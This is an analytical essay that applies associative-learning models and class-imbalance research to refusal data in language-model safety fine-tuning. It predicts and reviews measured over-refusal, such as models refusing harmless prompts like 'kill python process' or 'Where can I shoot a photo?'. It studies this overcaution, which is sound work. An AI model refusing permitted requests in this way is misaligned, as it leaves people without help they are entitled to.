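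In 2020, Paskewitz and Jones simplified EXIT to see which of its many components mattered. One of the resulting models is NNRAS, a neural network with rapid attentional shifts. According to R Documentation's *A Neural Network with Rapid Attentional Shifts (NNRAS)*, it replaces EXIT's separate attention settings for each combination of cues with a single salience value for each cue. Attention shifts ten times on each trial, and the model stores part of the result in those values. C ends up with a high salience and keeps it in any new combination, including BC.

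Both models predict that distraction weakens the effect by interfering with the shift, as the Psychonomic Society explains in *Don't think too much … it might make you irrational*. This fits the finding that people who had to remember digits showed no preference for the rare disease.

Dome and Wills compared the models with the answers of individual people. EXIT could reproduce the widest range of human patterns, but it could also produce the most patterns that nobody showed, which makes its good fit weaker evidence for the model. NNRAS did best on most measures of fit, but it tied with OSCAR, Dome and Wills's own model, on a measure that rewards matching human patterns and penalises producing others.

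Because OSCAR learns by reconstructing whole patterns, it also learns from what is missing. It explains the preference mainly by inhibition. A becomes so strongly linked to the common disease that C develops a strong inhibitory link to that disease on AC trials. B's inhibitory link to the rare disease is weaker, so when B and C appear together, OSCAR suppresses the common disease more and favors the rare one. OSCAR also reproduces people's roughly equal gaze at B and C during the test, which the other models can't. But Dome and Wills don't know how it would produce the stronger brain response to C.

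Chen, Don and Livesey (2023), in *Attention biases in the inverse base-rate effect*, question whether attention requires prediction error at all. In their model, a cue attracts attention if it is unexpected in the setting and strongly linked to some outcome. If B appears on 75% of trials and C on 25%, and the constant that governs how fast novelty fades is set to 2, novelty alone would draw about 2.7 times as much attention to C as to B. They report that the model accounts surprisingly well for the main results. A preference for the rare outcome therefore doesn't prove that errors shifted the learner's attention.

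EXIT shifts attention within a single trial, after it receives the correct answer and before it changes any weight. Standard fine-tuning has no equivalent step. A transformer's attention determines how much each token draws on other tokens, and training adjusts the weights behind it gradually, along with all the others. Dome and Wills warn against taking the comparison between their attention weights and a transformer's too far.

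This makes the delta rule the more natural starting point for a language model, but not a reliable one. A deep network changes its own features as it learns, so the identity may no longer hold, and we can't tell from the algebra which way the network would depart from it.

### The same cues in refusal data

In safety data, the common outcome is a helpful answer and the rare one is a refusal. The shared cue A is ordinary wording such as "How do I", B is a harmless context such as Python programming, and C is an alarming feature such as the word "kill". "How do I sort a list in Python?" is an AB request with a helpful answer, and "How do I kill my neighbour?" is an AC request with a refusal.

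A user who types only "kill python process" has sent a BC request. With 99 ordinary requests for each refusal, the delta rule gives an 82% chance of a helpful answer, while the attention example makes refusal more likely than a helpful answer. The full question, "How do I kill a Python process?", also contains A, which raises the delta rule's figure to 96% and gives a tie between answering and refusing in the attention example. If the attention model predicts behaviour better, over-refusal should be worse for terse requests than for politely worded ones.

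The percentages illustrate direction and relative size and are not forecasts. I calculated them by treating a request as two or three separate cues of equal strength, with no learned associations to any of them before fine-tuning. A real model may represent "kill" differently beside "Python" than beside "neighbour", in which case the harmless request might not contain C. The alarming feature could also be an intention to do harm rather than a word.

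With those reservations, the two models make the following predictions:

1. **Early training.** Both models at first give rare cases the common answer, so a briefly trained model should comply with some of the very requests it is learning to refuse. On BC, the delta rule's lean toward helping is greatest fairly early and then declines a little. The attention model also starts by helping but switches to refusing once C has taken over from A.

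2. **Conflicting cues.** At the end of training, the delta rule gives A and BC the same answer, which is to help. The attention model helps with A and refuses BC. The comparison between the two matters more than the refusal rate on BC, because a model that has become cautious about everything would refuse both.

3. **A missing rare cue.** If a harmful request, such as the one about the neighbours' back door, lacks the alarming feature that the training refusals had in common, both models answer it. Under-generalization of this kind therefore can't decide between the models.

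4. **No shared cue.** Suppose the harmful and harmless training requests have no wording in common. The delta rule then leans slightly further toward helping when the distinctive cues conflict, from 82% to 91% at 99:1. In the attention model, the preference for refusing disappears, because ordinary wording no longer causes errors on harmful requests.

5. **Training order.** Suppose a model learns to help first and then trains only on refusals. With squared error and enough training, the delta rule ends with A at 0.25 for helping and 0.5 for refusing, and BC has the same scores. It would refuse a request that contained nothing but ordinary wording. The attention model protects what it learned about A, so it still helps with A and refuses only when C is present.

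The last prediction reverses which model is more prone to over-refusal. On a steady mixture, the attention model refuses too much when cues conflict. After a block of pure refusals, the delta rule refuses more widely, because it has learned to associate "How do I" with refusal. The attention model then over-refuses only requests that contain something alarming.

The delta rule has the same problem with Kruschke's equal-frequency experiment. It could match people's preference for the late outcome on BC only by predicting that outcome for A as well.

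### Tests on neural networks

A brief literature search found no experiment that trained a language model on AB and AC and then tested it on BC, though two lines of work come close.

Qiao applies tests from animal learning to linear transformers, which store what they read in a compact memory. One of them, DeltaNet, updates this memory by a rule that matches Rescorla–Wagner term for term. Qiao trained small models on general association tasks and found that models with this rule showed blocking, while models with softmax attention, the kind used in standard transformers, didn't. The other tests include unlearning an association and pairing an old cue with a new outcome, but not the AB/AC design. Qiao limits the correspondence to what a model learns while it reads a prompt. It doesn't cover the slower training that changes the model's weights, which produces refusals.

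Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the right training data but a different test. They fine-tuned models on pairs of facts that shared most of their wording (A) and differed in one part (B or C), with AB 10 to 100 times as frequent as AC. They then asked about AC and measured how often the model gave the answer to AB. To allow for imperfect learning, they divided that rate by the model's accuracy on AB.

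Llama-2-7B scored 46% at a ratio of 10:1 and 71% at 100:1 on questions about when an event happened. It scored 79% and 100% on random token sequences, which rule out help or interference from earlier knowledge. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a related tendency in a pretrained model, Olmo-7B. When a question combined two conditions, the model often satisfied one and ignored the other, typically when the training text contained a more frequent alternative to the ignored condition. This evidence is less controlled because the conditions differ in much more than frequency.

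Zhang and colleagues call their result over-generalization of the common pattern. For the rare category, it is an extreme form of under-generalization, because the models they tested failed on cases in their training data. Both the delta rule and the attention models allow this failure early in training but not at the end, when they get AC right.

The delta rule also accounts for the finding that errors increased as the shared part became longer. If AB is fully learned before AC has had any effect, and A consists of n equal cues, A alone predicts the common answer with a strength of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one shared cue and 0.91 for ten. An attention model that hasn't yet shifted its attention would behave similarly, so this finding doesn't favour either model.

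Errors this frequent would also spoil a test on BC. A model that hasn't learned what C means will give the common answer to BC for that reason alone, whereas people in the medical experiments had usually learned the rare disease well. A fair test would fine-tune a model until it gets both AB and AC right, and then compare its answers to A and BC. It would also need to swap the words used as B and C between runs. Otherwise a preference for the rare outcome might only mean that one of the words already had a larger feature or already made refusal more likely.

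## Neural networks trained on unbalanced classes

A fair test on BC needs a model that has learned the rare category, and networks tend to learn rare categories late. Most research on this delay uses classifiers trained from random weights on many examples of some classes and few of others. These networks often get worse at the rare classes early in training.

### Why the rare class gets worse first

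In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) trained a network on two classes at a ratio of 60:1, computing each step from the whole dataset. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare one. After about 200 epochs the network still hadn't begun to learn the rare class.

The reason lies in how the gradients of the two classes add up. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the common examples and g_r the gradient on the rare ones. A training step moves the weights against the sum of the two. If the step is small, the loss on the rare examples changes in proportion to −g_r · (g_c + g_r), so it falls only if

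1 + C cos α > 0,

where C is the length of g_c divided by the length of g_r, and α is the angle between them. If the lengths are equal, the condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, though, C is close to the imbalance ratio, because so many more common examples contribute. At 60:1 the angle has to be less than about 91 degrees, so almost any conflict between the classes makes the rare loss rise.

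The classes conflict most directly over the weights they share. In the earlier example with 990 ordinary requests and 10 refusals, the pushes on "Sorry" totaled 9.8 up and 19.8 down. These pushes are exactly opposed and C is about 2, so the condition fails. If the model instead starts with a 50% chance of "Sorry", as a two-way classifier with random weights might, the pushes are 5 up and 495 down, and C is 99.

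Performance on the rare class recovers once the network gets nearly all the common examples right, because smaller errors on those examples produce smaller gradients. Francazi and colleagues conclude that learning depends on the ratio of the classes' gradient lengths, and that the ratio of class sizes matters only because it affects that ratio. The two ratios are roughly equal early in training but later diverge. A class that was the same size as the others but harder to learn could cause the same problem.

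They tested this by scaling the class gradients to the same length before adding them, which makes C equal to 1. The initial drop disappeared. By about epoch 200, this version had passed the best result ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs.

With small batches, however, the drop came back. The noise in an average over n examples shrinks as 1/√n. A batch of 128 from the example dataset has about 1.3 refusals and 127 ordinary answers, so the average refusal gradient is about ten times as noisy as the average gradient for ordinary answers, and scaling it up scales up the noise too. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class did work.

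*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same fall to zero and later recovery on several datasets. On a few others the imbalance made little difference, which fits an older view that imbalance does no harm when the classes are well separated.

### The base rate comes first

In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks in this early phase learn the optimal constant solution, the best single answer to give to every input. Under squared error, this is the average of the targets, which is the 1% base rate for the refusal data.

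The networks learned a task in which each of eight inputs had several labels, some shared by many inputs and others belonging to only one. Early in training, the outputs hardly differed between inputs and moved close to the average label. The networks distinguished the inputs only later.

Bias weights are one reason neural networks learn the average output first, because every example changes these weights. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with a bias and sufficiently symmetric data, the strongest pattern is the link between the average input and the average output. Gradient descent learns stronger patterns faster, so it learns this link first.

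A network without bias weights can also move toward the base rate if its inputs have enough in common. Such networks did so when trained on images of handwritten digits, which overlap a good deal. The tendency disappeared when the researchers put each digit class in its own part of a larger image, so that no two classes overlapped. Shared input features therefore play the same role as a bias. In the medical task, the shared cue A carries the base rate.

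People went through a similar phase. Over three days, volunteers learned which plants went with which planets. At first they chose the most widespread plants too often, even for planets that didn't have them, and a second group did the same. We can't tell from the experiment whether the cause in people resembles the one in networks, but the result is consistent with people's tendency to name the common disease when they see only the symptom it shares with a rare one.

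### A small region that favours the rare class

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) describes the delay geometrically. It splits the total loss into a majority part and a minority part. In the majority-training zone, a small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority part. In the majority-adverse zone, such a step doesn't lower the majority part, so the decrease must come from the minority part.

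They prove that if the minority contributes little enough to the loss, the majority-adverse zone consists only of small balls, which shrink as that contribution shrinks. Each ball surrounds a point where training on the majority alone would stop, and each of these points has another close by where training on all the data would stop. A network therefore has to come very near a solution that ignores the minority before any step helps the minority at the majority's expense.

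One of their examples has a single weight, x. The majority loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority loss is 0.01(x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Their sum is lowest at about 0.0099. Starting from x = −2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, and both losses fall along the way. It takes about 450 more steps to cover 99% of the remaining 0.0099, and only the minority loss falls during these steps. If training starts at x = 2 instead, the minority loss falls until x reaches 1, then rises as x approaches 0.0099.

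The gap was similarly small in a real network, the image classifier ResNet-18. The solution for the majority alone and the solution for all the data differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights, but moving from one to the other still took 469 epochs on average.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one class cut from 5,000 images to 50. ResNet-18 needed almost four times as many epochs to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. This ratio was highest, at 5.5, for the smallest network, which has half a million weights. It was about 2.5 for the largest, which has 42 million.

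The theorem assumes that the majority loss curves in every direction around its resting points, but large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Weight decay adds a little curvature, but the smaller the curvature, the larger the balls become and the weaker the minority has to be for the theorem to apply. The measured delays are therefore probably a better guide to large models than the theorem.

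### Why the optimizer matters

Ordinary gradient descent makes the delay longer than necessary. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on Wikipedia text and grouped the words by frequency. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a batch, made little or no progress on the rarest words. Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, made progress on every frequency group. In smaller experiments, so did sign descent, a simpler method that keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

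An example with two classes shows why sign descent helps the rare class. Suppose each class has its own weight, which starts at a distance of 1 from its best value. The loss is the sum of half the squared distance for each class, weighted by 0.99 for the common class and 0.01 for the rare one. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies the common class's distance by 0.01 at each step and the rare class's distance by 0.99. Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from both distances at each step.

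| Steps taken | Gradient descent: common | Gradient descent: rare | Sign descent: common | Sign descent: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a step size of 0.05, sign descent could finish both classes in 20 steps. Gradient descent can't be sped up this way, because with a step size much above 2 the common weight would overshoot further each time. In a slightly more realistic setting, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a class with frequency π falls as 1/(πt) under gradient descent, where t is training time. Under sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π.

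This works because each class has its own weight. When classes share a weight, the optimizer receives only the sum of their pushes. For "Sorry" that sum is 10 down, and dividing by its size changes how far the weight moves but not its direction. Adam should therefore shorten the delay but not always prevent the initial drop.

Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) observed roughly this in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*. They also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens. With AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and the newer optimizer Muon, this loss first spiked and then fell. With SGD, it rose throughout the experiment, while the loss on the other tokens fell steadily.

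Their theory gives an upper bound on the time a network spends in the initial phase, when every step favours the majority. The bound grows as 1/ψ² for gradient descent and 1/ψ for sign descent, where ψ measures the strength of the minority's contribution. Halving ψ quadruples the first bound and doubles the second. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that sign descent always leaves this phase sooner. The bounds suggest that its advantage should grow as 1/ψ. In linear regressions on two datasets, it grew as 1/ψ^0.90 on one and only 1/ψ^0.37 on the other.

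Adam's advantage over SGD also depends on batch size. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that SGD falls behind Adam with large batches, especially on rare tokens, but that the same imbalance doesn't cause this gap with small batches.

Adam can also make a model underestimate rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that Adam's estimate of gradient size is largest just after a rare token appears. It therefore shrinks the upward push that the token has just earned, and then enlarges the small downward pushes that follow. Whether this matters depends on

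κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB),

where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ sets how slowly Adam's estimate changes. The bias becomes large when κ exceeds 1. For the refusal data, with batches of 128 and the usual β₂ of 0.999, κ is below 0.001 and the bias is negligible. With batches of four and a β₂ of 0.95, κ would be 1.25, and Kar's formula for evenly spaced refusals would put the long-run probability of "Sorry" at about 72% of its true frequency.

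### Oversampling, weighting and logit adjustment

Developers can also correct the imbalance directly. Oversampling repeats rare examples until the classes are equally frequent. Loss weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on each rare example, here by 99. Both methods give the same average gradient, but with weighting the gradient varies more from batch to batch. About a quarter of the batches of 128 would contain no refusals, and in a batch with only one or two, each would have a very large effect on the update. Oversampling gives every batch about 64 refusals, although they are all copies of the same ten.

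Both methods make the network learn the rare class earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, and re-weighting makes the strengths nearly equal.

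Balancing the classes raises the best constant answer from a 1% chance of refusing to a 50% chance. A network that learns the constant answer first would therefore go through a phase of refusing far too much, and a short training run might end during that phase.

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects the model's scores instead. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' rule. Subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit gives the score the model would produce if all classes were equally common. If refusals are outnumbered 99 to 1, this multiplies the odds of refusing by 99. A 10% chance of refusal becomes 92%, and a 0.1% chance becomes 9%.

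Developers can also build the adjustment into the training loss. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) shows that a rare example then produces a larger error than a common one with the same logit, so the model learns from it for longer.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares the two approaches on 100 classes of images, where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. All three versions in the table used the same method to create extra training images.

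| Method | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

Logit adjustment alone gained eight points on the rare classes and lost two on the common ones. Using both methods corrects for the imbalance twice, and performance on the common classes dropped sharply as a result.

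The derivation of logit adjustment assumes that examples of each class look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) objects that a handful of examples can't represent a rare class well enough for this to hold. Ten harmful requests, for example, can't represent every kind of harm. Logit adjustment would make a model more likely to refuse requests in general, but if the model had learned to react to the word "kill" instead of to intent, it would still do so.

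### Why weights can lose their effect

Weighting can also lose its effect as large networks train. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect of most weights was indistinguishable from that of no weighting. Models with different weights made the same predictions about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point.

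A small network that can't fit all the data has to make mistakes somewhere, and weights influence where. A large network can get every training example right, so it faces no such choice. It can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Let m be the log-odds that the model gives the correct class. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of 256 turns this into

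256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as adding a fixed offset of 5.5 to the log-odds, which matters a great deal when m is 3 and very little when m is 50. In linear models, gradient descent gradually moves the boundary toward the one with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so weighting or repeating an example doesn't change it. The (ln r)/3 lean on BC remains because BC lies exactly on this boundary, where even a small fixed offset decides the answer.

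L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, restored some of the effect of the class weights because it stops the log-odds from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfying that the effect of the class weights would depend on an unrelated regularization setting.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) argues in reply that the exponential loss causes it. If the loss instead falls as a power of m, such as 1/m, giving an example a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing its m by 4. Because this changes m by a proportion rather than a fixed amount, the effect doesn't fade as m grows. The paper proves this for linear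 classifiers, but standard fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, whose tail is exponential.

### What changes in fine-tuning

A chat model doesn't start from random weights, which changes the first step. Suppose it already helps with almost everything and opens with "Sorry" only 0.1% of the time. The 1,000 examples then push "Sorry" up by a total of 9.99 and down by 0.99. Refusals dominate the gradient although they are 1% of the data, and there is no initial drop. If the model already refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, the refusals push up by a total of only 1, so they change the model little.

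The pull toward the base rate probably carries over to safety fine-tuning, but a model that almost never refuses would approach that rate from below. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) finds that imbalance pulls a linear classifier's bias to the same value wherever it starts, so such a model should begin by refusing everything slightly more often. The chat-format markers around each message could act as the shared input, since they appear in every prompt. If refusals made up 1% of the data, the effect would hardly show. If they made up half, with or without oversampling, the model might seriously over-refuse for a short time. This prediction comes from much simpler models, and confirming it would require frequent tests during the first few dozen steps.

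Pretrained features should also shorten the delay. A model that already represents harmful intent distinctly has well-separated classes, and imbalance did little harm in that case. But good features may not remove the delay entirely. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, froze all of a small transformer except its output layer, and SGD still lagged well behind sign descent. The experiment shows that frequency can slow learning in the last layer alone, although frozen features aren't necessarily good.

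The results on rare words transfer less well to refusals, because a refusal is a rare response made of ordinary words. A pretrained model has already seen "Sorry" many times and has to learn when to say it. Most fine-tuning also uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which should avoid the worst of the learning delay seen under plain gradient descent.

Results about the end of training matter least for a short run. With batches of 128, four epochs on the example dataset take about 32 steps, far too few for Adam to settle into the bias that Kar describes. Class weights should also keep much of their influence over so few steps. But that influence can fade even in a pretrained model, as Byrd and Lipton found when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. It could fade quickly in a large model that memorizes its ten refusals, because a weight of 99 has little effect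 once the error it multiplies is close to zero.

The average loss is a poor measure of how well a model has learned the rare class. As Kunstner and colleagues note, at 99:1 the rare class supplies only 1% of the examples, so slow progress on it may have little effect on the average. Refusals would count for even less because they are short. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off could have a model that still answers harmful requests.

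## A few hundred refusals added to an instruction dataset

Researchers study what a model learns from the refusals in its training data by varying those refusals and testing the resulting models. The effect could depend on the number of refusals, their share of the data (the mixing ratio), or the range of requests they cover. These factors are hard to separate because adding refusals to a fixed dataset usually increases all three.

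### The first experiment

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on 20,000 general instructions, and 44 of its first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. The harmful requests in these examples came from questions that people had written to provoke an earlier chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses.

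A separate model scored the responses for harmfulness. The scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The smallest set may have had less effect partly because networks learn rare classes late. Standard tests of general ability showed no loss, but over-refusal rose. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

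Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the others, because the share of safety examples rose along with their number, and a larger random sample also covers more kinds of harm.

The result doesn't fit the delta rule neatly either. With ten ordinary examples for each refusal, the rule predicts a 68% chance of helping when a harmless cue and an alarming one conflict, but this model was too cautious on most such prompts. In that respect it resembles the people who choose the rare disease. But over-refusal increased as refusals became more common, which the delta rule predicts, whereas people's preference for the rare disease was, if anything, slightly stronger when the disease was rarer. Perhaps LLaMA already linked words like "shoot" and "kill" to harm before fine-tuning, which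 would have given the alarming cue more weight from the start.

### The same refusals with more ordinary data

To separate the effect of the number of refusals from the effect of their share of the data, an experiment has to keep the refusals fixed and change the rest of the data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto did this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) with a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. They first trained it on 291,223 general instructions, after which it refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on a much smaller mixture of refusals, helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests, and general instructions.

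Their first attempt at a larger mixture nearly doubled over-refusal, to 50%. They had increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which gave 1,539 refusals, but left the general examples at 200, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. In the next version they kept the same refusals and raised the general examples to 1,700, and over-refusal dropped to 23.5%. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so the researchers also increased the helpful answers from 145 to 280, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%. The number of refusals didn't change, so it can't explain either improvement.

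Menezes and colleagues developed these versions by trial and error, so they followed them with a controlled scan. They trained six models with different amounts of general data, keeping the number of refusals at 1,539 and helpful answers at 280.

| General share | General examples | Refusal share | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 76% | 16 | 11 |
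| 20% | 455 | 68% | 16 | 5 to 11 |
| 30% | 780 | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 1,213 | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 1,819 | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 2,729 | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The example counts and refusal shares come from the fixed parts of the mixture. The value of 5 at a 30% general share is derived from a combined score that Menezes and colleagues report, and the range at 20% is based on the steady fall they describe between 10% and 50%.

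Over-refusal rises again at 60%, but only by two prompts, and each mixture had only one training run. Menezes and colleagues say the rise could be noise. The earlier fall from 11 refusals to 2 is much harder to attribute to chance. Menezes and colleagues recommend a general share of 40%, although their combined score is nearly the same at 30% and 50%.

The delta rule predicts the direction of the fall. When cues conflict, it predicts a tendency to refuse that becomes a tendency to help once the ordinary examples outnumber the refusals, here at a general share of about 41%. That is close to the recommended mixture, but the match may well be a coincidence, because the 34 harmless prompts don't isolate conflicting cues. The runs also differed in length. Each model trained on every refusal three times, but the 60% run had more than twice as many examples as the 10% run, so it took more steps.

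On a larger test, the final version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones (95% interval 5.8% to 14.3%). But the scan's results still come from the small test sets. The model is also weak, scoring about as well as random guessing on Brazilian multiple-choice exams. A stronger model might need less general data to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so its best mixture may be different. Even at the 60% setting, refusals made up a third of the fine-tuning data, so they were rare only in comparison with the 291,223 instructions the model had seen before.

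### More refusals in the same proportion

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite comparison, varying the number of examples while keeping the composition fixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 general instructions without safety data, and then on safety data alone. Some runs used TRIDENT, a large safety dataset with two versions, Core and Edge. Others used the researchers' own set of 2,400 examples. Half of these were contrast examples, which are harmless prompts that share most of their features with harmful requests, paired with safe, helpful answers.

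| Safety-stage training data | Examples | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| Li and colleagues, safety examples only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Li and colleagues, half safety and half contrast | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
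| Li and colleagues, contrast examples only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The figures are averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. Training on eight to eleven times as many TRIDENT examples made little difference to either error. Replacing half of the safety examples with contrast examples halved over-refusal but led to about two more harmful answers in a hundred. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed a similar pattern, although its over-refusal rose by two to five points with the full TRIDENT sets.

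Li and colleagues settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 contrast examples after a two-stage search. They first trained on safety examples alone, from 600 to 1,800 in steps of 200. The rate of harmful answers on 2,000 validation prompts fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 0.85% with 1,200, and then only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal changed little, staying between 11.4% and 13.0%.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with five different numbers of contrast examples, from 600 to 1,400. With 1,200 safety examples, over-refusal fell from 12.0% without any contrast examples to 4.0% with 600 of them and 1.4% with 1,200, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 0.85% to 1.10%. The optimum isn't sharp, since using 1,400 of each gave 1.05% harmful answers and 1.6% over-refusal, a difference of one prompt in each validation set. The best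 numbers may also depend on the training settings, which they had chosen in a separate grid search over learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. For the main results in the table, they used a learning rate ten times higher.

A bigger concern is that the validation set understated the chosen mixture's over-refusal. The rate was 1.4% there but averaged 27.7% across the five outside test sets, ranging from 11% to 52%. The higher learning rate may explain some of the gap, but the harmless validation prompts also came from the same process as the contrast examples, so they resembled the training data much more closely than the outside prompts did.

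*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap after adding 1,300 contrast examples to 12,000 general ones. For Llama-3 8B, the share of harmless prompts that received at least partial help rose from 57% to 99% on the paper's own test set, but only from 45% to 65% on a harder outside set. Safety didn't fall on any of four tests. The general data must already have contained refusals, because the model handled nearly all harmful requests safely without the new examples. The new examples made up a tenth of the resulting dataset, so they can't have lowered the share of refusals by more than about a tenth. A change that small is unlikely to explain such a large fall in over-refusal, but the new examples also added a kind of harmless request that the general data rarely contained.

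### One percent of safety data with opposite effects

The effect of a given number and share of safety examples also depends on which dataset they come from. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that already refuse many harmful requests but refuse fewer after fine-tuning on an ordinary task. They used seven tasks, including mathematics, translation and coding, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 per run. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, averaged over the tasks and three test sets.

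| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With balanced BeaverTails refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With balanced Aegis refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made all three models more harmful, while random examples from Aegis, another public safety dataset, made all three safer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in BeaverTails. If a random sample includes harmful answers, it trains the model to produce them.

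The balanced rows support this. They use a method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which identified refusals of harmful requests as especially effective safety examples. The method keeps only those refusals and samples them evenly across types of harm. It removed most of the damage BeaverTails caused, but Llama and Qwen were still somewhat more harmful than with no safety data. Covering many types of harm therefore isn't enough if the examples are poor.

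Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data when they trained the models on grade-school mathematics problems. Adding more BeaverTails data led to more harmful answers. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. They suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the models overfitted to those and failed to learn a broader boundary. If so, too many similar refusals caused the models to under-generalize.

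The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the coverage at a fixed ratio. It also has to fit their observation that over-refusal generally rose as harmful answers fell. A model that overfits to a few risks might refuse harmless requests near those risks while answering harmful requests elsewhere, and a single average for each type of error wouldn't show this.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on error-driven learning. They divided the harmful requests in Aegis into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal so that differences in wording couldn't affect the comparison. Training on the hard requests led to fewer harmful answers than training on the easy ones in all three models.

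We would expect this if learning depends on error, because training a model on refusals it already gives barely changes it. But the hard requests may also have covered topics that received little attention in the model's earlier safety training, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of error size and coverage.

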